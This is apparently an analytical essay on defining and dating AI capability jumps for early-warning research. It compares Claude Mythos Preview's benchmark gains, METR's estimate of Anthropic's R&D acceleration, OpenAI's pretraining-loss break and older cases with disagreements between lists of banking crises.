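### Three dates

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which tracks how much code each engineer contributes, marks the internal access and the release as separate events.

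Mythos Preview never had a general release. Two successors were released more widely, Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that subscribers might have to pay extra for Fable 5 after 23 June, so the wider release probably came by that date.

The table applies the rule for shifted dates. It keeps the earlier models at their release dates and assumes the score was the same on all three days.

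| Event | Date | Jump at 13.6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 24 February 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Announcement and access for partners | 7 April 2026 | 5.1 months |
| General release of a successor | 23 June 2026 at the latest | 2.6 months |

The February figure is too high if Anthropic's staff also had Opus 4.6 before its release. If they had it six weeks early, the two shifts cancel and the jump is 5.1 months again. The early version may also have been weaker than the finished one. The June figure is flawed because Fable 5 is a different model and should have its own score.

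The slope ratio is even more sensitive to mixed dates. If Mythos Preview is dated to 24 February and Opus 4.6 to its release, the two are about 19 days apart. A gain of 8.1 points in that time is about 155 points a year, or 11 times the earlier rate.

### The same model on other metrics

The jump may nearly disappear on the public ECI scale. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, converted the AECI score to that scale and placed Mythos Preview near the earlier trend. The conversion is necessarily rough because few results link the two indexes, but the 5.8 points come from a scale built mostly on one company's internal tests. METR's central estimate of 16 hours is also close to trend, although METR gives it as a minimum.

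Cybersecurity tests show a larger gain. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6 and 65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It solved every challenge in every attempt on Cybench, an older set of security puzzles, so Cybench can no longer measure its lead.

Anthropic's largest reported gain was in exploiting flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. But almost all of its successes used the same two flaws, so the test measures performance on a couple of hard problems more than broad skill. With so few earlier successes, any estimate of the jump in years would also depend almost entirely on the curve an analyst chose.

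In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, the size of the jump varies by task. In the table's last column, the earlier trend is the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 over two and a half months.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Jump on a linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 0.6 months |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 15 months |
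| Internal research suite (score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 10 months |
| Speeding up a piece of low-level code | 252× | 190× | 399× | no earlier gain |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | no earlier gain |
| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | no earlier gain |

One gap between two models is a very poor basis for a trend, and these sizes should not go on any list. Still, the same model in the same week was level with expectations or more than a year ahead, depending on the task. An exponential trend puts it half a month behind on the language-model task.

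On the low-level code task, Opus 4.6 reached 427× with experimental supporting software, higher than Mythos Preview's 399×. An analyst who counts that result would conclude that Mythos Preview set no record there.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven months after the announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the faster trend had continued. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic could redact anything not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

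Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

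METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end of this range is well below the confidence interval, so the interval leaves out uncertainty from the analyst's choices. A ratio of 1.1 would mean the slope barely changed, leaving little to list as a capability jump.

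Progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace produces a modest jump by AI Impacts' measure. After a year, Anthropic would be 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend. Getting two years ahead would take about two years and three months at that pace.

The later data do help show whether the faster rate would last, which Anthropic left open in April. The trend in METR's graph since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, almost the same as the 28.8 Anthropic found after the break at Opus 4.5. The index may have shifted between the two analyses, so the match could be partly luck. But if Mythos Preview had been only a one-off gain, the rate should have fallen back towards 15 points a year by the autumn.

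### Models nobody outside could use

METR's graph includes models that Anthropic had not released, under names such as Model 2 and Model 3 Early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. He says that adding the recent internal models raised the slope ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

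Unreleased models have no release date, so an analyst must date them another way. On METR's graph, Model 2 and Model 3 Early each share a date with a different public model. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) takes this to mean that each pair came from the same pre-trained model, saved at different stages of later training. The scores within the pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

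Dating every model by the same kind of event avoids one distortion. Suppose an analyst dated the newest unreleased model by its first internal use and all the others by release. If that moved the last point 42 days earlier, as it would for Mythos Preview, a gain measured over a year would appear to take only ten and a half months. A ratio of 1.9 would become about 2.1, with no change in any model.

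The problem is worst at the end of a series because unreleased models tend to fall there. The baseline from 2024 and 2025 consists largely of models dated by release, so a cautious analyst would fit the trend twice, once with every model and once with only the public ones.

### Did the field break a second time?

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which would miss a threshold of 1.5. METR gives two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, so part of their apparent speed-up would be a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its trend the better guide to real progress.

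nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun that year and still active in November 2026, has a simpler explanation. In the public ECI, the 2024 speed-up was a speed-up of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's own frontier shows no break that year. Anthropic's break came in late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, and whichever was ahead set the frontier. If the field had sped up twice, it would now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't.

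In an invented example, Lab A speeds up after year 2, from 8 points a year to 16, and Lab B speeds up after year 4, from 10 to 20.

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Frontier of the field | Gain in the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 100 | |
| 2 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 8 |
| 3 | 124 | 118 | 124 | 16 |
| 4 | 140 | 128 | 140 | 16 |
| 5 | 156 | 148 | 156 | 16 |
| 6 | 172 | 168 | 172 | 16 |
| 7 | 188 | 188 | 188 | 16 |
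| 8 | 204 | 208 | 208 | 20 |

Lab B doubles its pace, but the frontier's pace doesn't change until year 8, when Lab B takes the lead and the yearly gain rises by only a quarter. The field therefore has one large break, after year 2, and this small one. METR's 1.4 seems to fall between the two in size, though its baseline starts in March 2024 and so includes much of OpenAI's faster period.

An indicator based on totals can mislead in the opposite direction, by signalling an acceleration when no company has changed its pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. The total sped up mainly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company,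 became a larger part of it.

nostalgebraist also questions the cause. If OpenAI sped up in 2024 because it began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, Anthropic may simply have done the same thing a year later. Many people instead credit coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, with speeding up Anthropic's research in 2025, although agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's break.

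*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025, which is the break nostalgebraist wants to explain.

A company can expand reinforcement learning without growing its total compute any faster by moving compute from other stages of training. METR saw figures for each stage, so it may have been able to rule this out, but the redactions make that hard for outsiders to check. nostalgebraist's account seems the simpler explanation for late 2025. It is less convincing for the models of autumn 2026, because a change in training methods a year earlier doesn't obviously explain why the internal trend was still continuing at the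 faster rate.

For an episode list, the cause of a jump matters less than how the analyst counts episodes. A list for the whole field should include 2024 but probably not late 2025. A list for single developers should include an OpenAI episode in 2024 and an Anthropic episode in late 2025, and an analyst should test an indicator of Anthropic's behaviour only against the Anthropic episode.

### Another developer, another metric

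OpenAI's models show a second break on a different metric, pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

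The loss series has no break in 2024, when OpenAI's ECI scores began rising faster. That makes sense if the faster rise came from reinforcement learning, because loss measures a model before that stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a flawed basis for limits on development.

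By AI Impacts' formula, this is a big jump. Six months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.078, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. Subtracting the six months that passed leaves a jump of three years, above the two-year threshold that o1-mini narrowly missed.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the acceleration was probably a one-off catch-up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, according to gw, and the break coincides with a model code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described that model as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then have used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession.

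If gw is right, the earlier rate of 0.022 a year is too low a baseline because it reflects a stall. If that stall halved OpenAI's rate of progress, the jump shrinks from three years to about 1.3, which is below the two-year threshold.

### A jump and a faster trend together

Mowshowitz's argument concerns a step with no change in slope. dprkay used an AI coding tool to redraw METR's AECI graph with both a step at Mythos Preview and a new slope afterwards. This version fits the data quite well, and the new slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio was 1.69.

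Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out after it, and that is the reason to expect a step. If research had simply become faster, the next Opus model should have benefited too. To reconcile the gap with METR's finding on compute, dprkay suggested that METR may have meant only the change of slope, in which case more compute could still explain a one-off step at Mythos Preview.

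A step and a slope change can each account for part of the same gain, so a fit that allows a step will usually find a smaller slope change, as happened with the 2024 speed-up. For Anthropic, the ratio is 1.9 without the step and 1.63 with it. Both are above a threshold of 1.5, so the slope change stays on the list.

The step is harder to date. dprkay fitted lines to the Opus models without the Mythos ones and found a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. At those slopes the lines will soon meet, so either the Opus models will slow down or the Mythos models will speed up. dprkay thinks the Opus models may be catching up by learning from the stronger models' outputs. If so, the step at Mythos Preview is partly temporary for Anthropic's range as a whole, although the frontier by definition cannot fall.

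dprkay is frank about the limits of this kind of exercise. The error bars are very large, and the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected. AECI scores may also tend to form straight lines because people build new benchmarks in response to the latest models. One reading that dprkay considers plausible is an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently, which would make the episode a gradual steepening with no clear date.

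### The factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times that uplift.

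By August the answer was less clear. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A private version, which METR read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

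METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

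The slope ratio alone isn't enough to settle this, because it includes the effect of every cause of faster progress, while the threshold covers only the part due to AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, a ratio of 1.9 means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The same share gives about 2.4 at the top of METR's interval (2.8) and 1.4 at the bottom (1.5).

An analyst who lists the crossing as an episode would have to decide, on mostly secret evidence, whether to date it to July, to a later month, or not at all. It would also be a different kind of episode from the break in late 2025, because someone who extended Anthropic's faster trend from the spring could have predicted the crossing months ahead, while the old trend gave no sign of the break.

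## The cases side by side: which episodes count under which rule

The table shows which of seven cases would count as capability jumps under each of four rules. "Unknown" marks cells where the existing evidence is insufficient. The last column gives the gap between the earliest and latest dates an analyst could reasonably choose.

| Case | Ten years ahead of trend | Six months ahead of trend | Lasting slope ratio of 1.5 or more | Crossed a threshold people cared about | How far the date can move |
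|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No (3 to 6 years) | Yes | Unknown: only one earlier gain | Yes: roughly the level of an untrained person | Up to a year, between contests |
| AlphaGo | Only on the slow trend | Yes | Unknown: only one later gain | Yes: beat a professional | 5 months |
| GPT-3's arithmetic | Unknown: no earlier scores | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear: researchers drew the line afterwards | Unknown before the 2020 paper |
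| AlphaFold 2 | On 3 of 8 calculations | Yes, on all 8 | Unknown: scale nearly full | Yes, except on the hardest proteins | Up to 2 years, between contests |
| 2024 break | No | Depends on the trend | Yes on the ECI, no on METR's series | Unknown | 6 months |
| o3 | No on the ECI | Only with mixed dates or December scores | No break of its own | Unclear: only the unreleased version scored very high | 4 months |
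| Claude Mythos Preview | No | Just misses (5 months) | Yes for Anthropic, no for the field | Yes: building working attacks on software | 3.5 months, or 6.5 from the fitted break |

The threshold entry for AlexNet draws on AI Impacts, which found that image classifiers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, and five more to reach their 2020 performance. That puts the untrained level at about 2012, AlexNet's year. The threshold entry for Mythos Preview draws on Epoch AI, which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and called the model a major advance in developing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. The latest date for Mythos Preview is 9 June 2026, the release date Epoch AI gives for its public successor, Claude Fable 5.

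Each rule produces a different list. No case qualifies if it must be ten years ahead on every plausible trend. The six-month rule includes AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. The slope rule includes the 2024 break if the metric is the ECI, and Mythos Preview if the list covers only Anthropic. The threshold rule includes AlexNet, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and Mythos Preview. No case is on both the six-month list and the slope list.

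### Which choices matter most

The choice between jump size and slope ratio matters most, because no episode counts under both. The older cases count as jumps and the recent ones as changes of slope. Part of that difference comes from how often anyone measured progress. CASP tests protein prediction every two years, while the ECI's frontier has moved every few weeks since late 2024.

If the ECI were also a contest held every second June, the winners would have been GPT-3.5 in 2022, with 118.6 points in Epoch AI's earlier data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 with 130.0, and Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with 162.5. The gain from 2024 to 2026 equals 5.7 years of progress at the 2022–2024 rate. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of 3.7 years, slightly more than AlphaFold 2's 3.4 years on the 2012–2016 trend. GPT-3.5's error bar is wide, so the 3.7-year figure is rough, but the 2024 speed-up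 would clearly have looked like a single leap.

For the older cases, the next most important choice is the prior trend. One way to see how much it matters is to calculate how fast earlier progress would have had to be for the jump to equal exactly six months:

break-even rate = G / (0.5 + t)

G is the gain over the previous record and t is the number of years since that record. A case passes the six-month rule if earlier progress was slower than this.

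| Case | Break-even rate per year | Fastest plausible earlier rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (points of error) | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| AlphaGo, distributed version (rating points) | 807 | 300 |
| AlphaFold 2 (points on hard proteins) | 10.8 | 9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (AECI points) | 12.1 | 15.5 |

Earlier progress would have had to be more than two and a half times as fast as estimated to disqualify AlexNet or AlphaGo. AlexNet's margin is less certain than AlphaGo's because its earlier rate comes from a single year. AlphaFold 2 narrowly qualifies on its least favourable trend. Mythos Preview narrowly fails to qualify at both of its estimated earlier rates.

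The choice of date decides whether o3 qualifies but has little effect on whether the older cases do, because their jumps are measured in years. Even for a case that certainly qualifies, the date changes how early an indicator appears to have signalled the jump. This matters most for AlphaFold 2, whose possible dates span up to two years. A speed-up may have no exact date. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous.

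GPT-3's arithmetic remains the least settled case, for lack of earlier scores.

### When the indicator and the jump share their data

An indicator can appear to predict jumps simply because it uses the same numbers that define them. In the invented series below, the true score rises by 10 points every year, and the test measures it correctly except in year 3, when the result is 4 points too low.

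| Year | True score | Measured score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| 3 | 120 | 116 | 6 |
| 4 | 130 | 130 | 14 |
| 5 | 140 | 140 | 10 |

Suppose an analyst expects a stall before a jump and treats any annual gain below 8 points as a warning. The warning comes in year 3. In year 4 the gain is 14 points, against a measured rate of 8 points a year until then, so AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 14/8 − 1 = 0.75 years, or nine months. This passes the six-month rule, so the indicator counts as having given a correct warning a year ahead, although the underlying rate of progress never changed. A 4-point measurement error is realistic, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from about 5 points below its score to 4 above.

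If true progress is steady and every score has an independent random error of the same typical size, consecutive gains have a correlation of −0.5, because the error in the middle score raises one gain and lowers the other by the same amount. A test of a stall indicator on noisy scores will therefore show some predictive power even if real stalls predict nothing.

An indicator of faster progress has a related problem. Suppose it gives a warning when the best ECI score has risen by at least 2 points in six months. After the quiet year that followed GPT-4, it would have given one on 13 May 2024, when GPT-4o took the six-month gain to 2.6 points. That was four months before the first reasoning models, but the same spring scores move the fitted bend in the ECI back to April or May. Measured against that date, the indicator gives no advance notice, because it is detecting the speed-up it was supposed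 to predict.

Compute figures can mislead in the same way. If a list defines a jump as any model trained with ten times the expected compute, a rise in chip purchases will come before every episode, because a developer needs the chips before it can train the model. The list then can't show whether compute predicts capability.

RAND's study proposed using estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research as an indicator, but these estimates need particular care. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast rests partly on AECI scores, so it can't serve as an independent warning of the break in those scores. A survey, collected before the break, of how much time engineers save would be a fairer test of the indicator.

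Financial researchers face the same risk. The ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, maintains the *European financial crises database*, whose dates are based partly on an index of financial stress. Testing a component of that index against those dates is therefore partly testing the index against itself.

### How far lists of banking crises disagree

Banking crises, like AI jumps, have no official arbiter, so economists who build early-warning models choose among published lists. Chaudron and de Haan (2014), in *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises*, compared three of the most widely used, by Caprio and colleagues, Reinhart and Rogoff, and Laeven and Valencia. Their comparison covers 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

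κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the share of country-years that two lists classify the same way, and pe is the share they would match on by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement. The lists of systemic crises by Caprio and colleagues and by Laeven and Valencia match on 89 percent of country-years, but kappa is only 0.54, because most years have no crisis and chance alone would produce a match on 76 percent. Two lists of AI jumps would also agree about most months, because most months have no jump.

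Reinhart and Rogoff's list has a kappa of 0.49 with Laeven and Valencia's, partly because Reinhart and Rogoff include less severe crises. Their list has a kappa of 0.83 with the one by Caprio and colleagues, but they took many of their dates from that list. AI researchers who copy release dates from one database will likewise agree with each other, even where the database is wrong.

Chaudron and de Haan also examined individual crises using records of bank failures and losses. Three of these crises show how far the dates can differ.

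| Crisis | Caprio and colleagues | Reinhart and Rogoff | Laeven and Valencia | Failures and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US savings and loan associations | 1988–1991 | 1984–1991 | 1988 | Not systemic; worst in 1989 |
| Japan | 1992, no end date | 1992–1997 | 1997–2001 | November 1998 to August 2000 |
| Norway | 1990–1993 | 1987–1993 | 1991–1993 | December 1991 to April 1992 |

Reinhart and Rogoff's dates for Japan end before most of the banks failed. An indicator that moved in 1995 would be three years late by two of the lists and two years early by the third.

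As in the argument over Mythos Preview, whether the American case counts depends on scope. Failures wiped out 20 percent of the equity of savings and loan associations in February 1989 and another 20 percent in March. But these lenders held only about a quarter of the banking sector's equity, so the losses did not reach 10 percent of the whole sector's equity in any month.

### How the choice of list changed the results

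Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010), in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, compared four lists of banking crises. Pairs of lists disagreed on between 23 and 49.5 percent of first crisis years, and all four agreed on only 41 starting dates. In regressions that used only first crisis years, economic growth and real interest rates were the only predictors significant on every list.

Boyd and colleagues then replaced the lists of crises with sharp falls in bank lending or deposits. Deposit insurance, which guarantees customers' savings, had appeared to make crises more likely on three of the four lists, but it had no significant effect on the likelihood of these falls. They argue that the lists mostly record when governments stepped in, and that governments are more likely to step in where they insure deposits.

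The same delay can make an indicator look like a successful early warning. Falls in lending predicted crises on all four lists, and Boyd and colleagues concluded from this that the lists date crises too late. A list of AI episodes based on release dates has the same weakness.

In Širaňová and Zeleňák's comparison of banking crisis lists, allowing a one-year margin raised agreement between Reinhart and Rogoff's list and Laeven and Valencia's from 43 percent of starting years to more than 97 percent, but made little difference to which indicators worked. They tested nine indicators separately on three lists. With exact starting years, none was statistically significant on all three, even at the 10 percent level. Four were significant on two lists and five on none. Unemployment, for example, was significant on the lists by Caprio and colleagues and by Reinhart and Rogoff, but not on Laeven and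 Valencia's.

For AI, this suggests that a generous margin around each date won't make up for disagreement about which episodes count.

All the lists may also share a bias. Baron argues in *Identifying Banking Crises* that lists based on historical accounts favour the most sensational crises and those with the worst economic outcomes, while lists based on government action miss crises to which governments didn't respond. In *Banking Crises Without Panics*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020) used bank share prices to uncover forgotten crises. A list of AI jumps assembled from memory would similarly favour televised matches and large product launches. A mechanical search avoids this bias but brings back the problem of shared data, since a list built from share prices is a poor test of share prices as an indicator.

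### Fixing the definition before looking at the indicator

The safest way to build an episode list is to settle every choice that could change it before anyone plots the indicator:

1. Decide whether the list covers the whole field or one developer, and whom the warning is for.
2. Choose the metric, record which version of it applies, and keep the benchmarks and compute figures behind it out of the indicator.
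3. Write down the trend rule: the shape of the curve, how far back it goes, how many earlier records it needs and when a new trend begins.
4. Set the size threshold, in months or as a slope ratio. For a slope ratio, also say how much later data has to confirm it.
5. Choose the dating rule that suits the indicator, and apply it to every model, including those that make up the earlier trend.
6. Publish the definition with a date on it, and only then look at the indicator.

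A trial on real data shows why the trend rule needs so much detail. Suppose we measure the whole field by ECI and date models by release. The trend is a straight line from GPT-4 to the previous record, a model needs at least two earlier records, and the threshold is six months. Of the 16 records in Epoch AI's data up to June 2026 that this rule can assess, four pass.

| Model | Gain in points | Earlier rate per year | Jump |
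|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 38 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 10 months |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 24 months |
| o1, December 2024 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7 months |

The rule excludes o3, which is 2.7 months ahead. But it ranks GPT-4 Turbo first because the frontier had barely moved in the year before, even though the model gained only 1.1 points, far less than the error in its score. Requiring four earlier records would remove both spring models and leave o1-mini and o1, which probably belong to one episode.

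That requirement seems sensible, but an analyst who adds it now has adjusted the rule to get a better-looking list. An honest analyst would also report the original result and test the revised rule on scores that were not used to revise it, such as those from another index.

In its April 2026 study of the speed-up, Epoch AI chose its six-month forecasting horizon in advance. It also removed data points one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would win. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials stayed among the best candidates. An analyst can test an episode list in a similar way, by removing each episode in turn and checking whether the indicator still looks useful. The analyst can also run the indicator on simulated scores that rise steadily with realistic errors, and count how many jumps it falsely predicts.

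After that, the analyst should report the results under several lists. Suppose an indicator moved before AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the 2024 break, but not before AlexNet or Mythos Preview. It then gave warning of two of the three episodes on the six-month list (67 percent), one of the two on the slope list (50 percent) and two of the four on the threshold list (50 percent). Publishing the counts with the percentages shows how few episodes each is based on, and reporting several lists lets readers see how the choice of definition affects the result.
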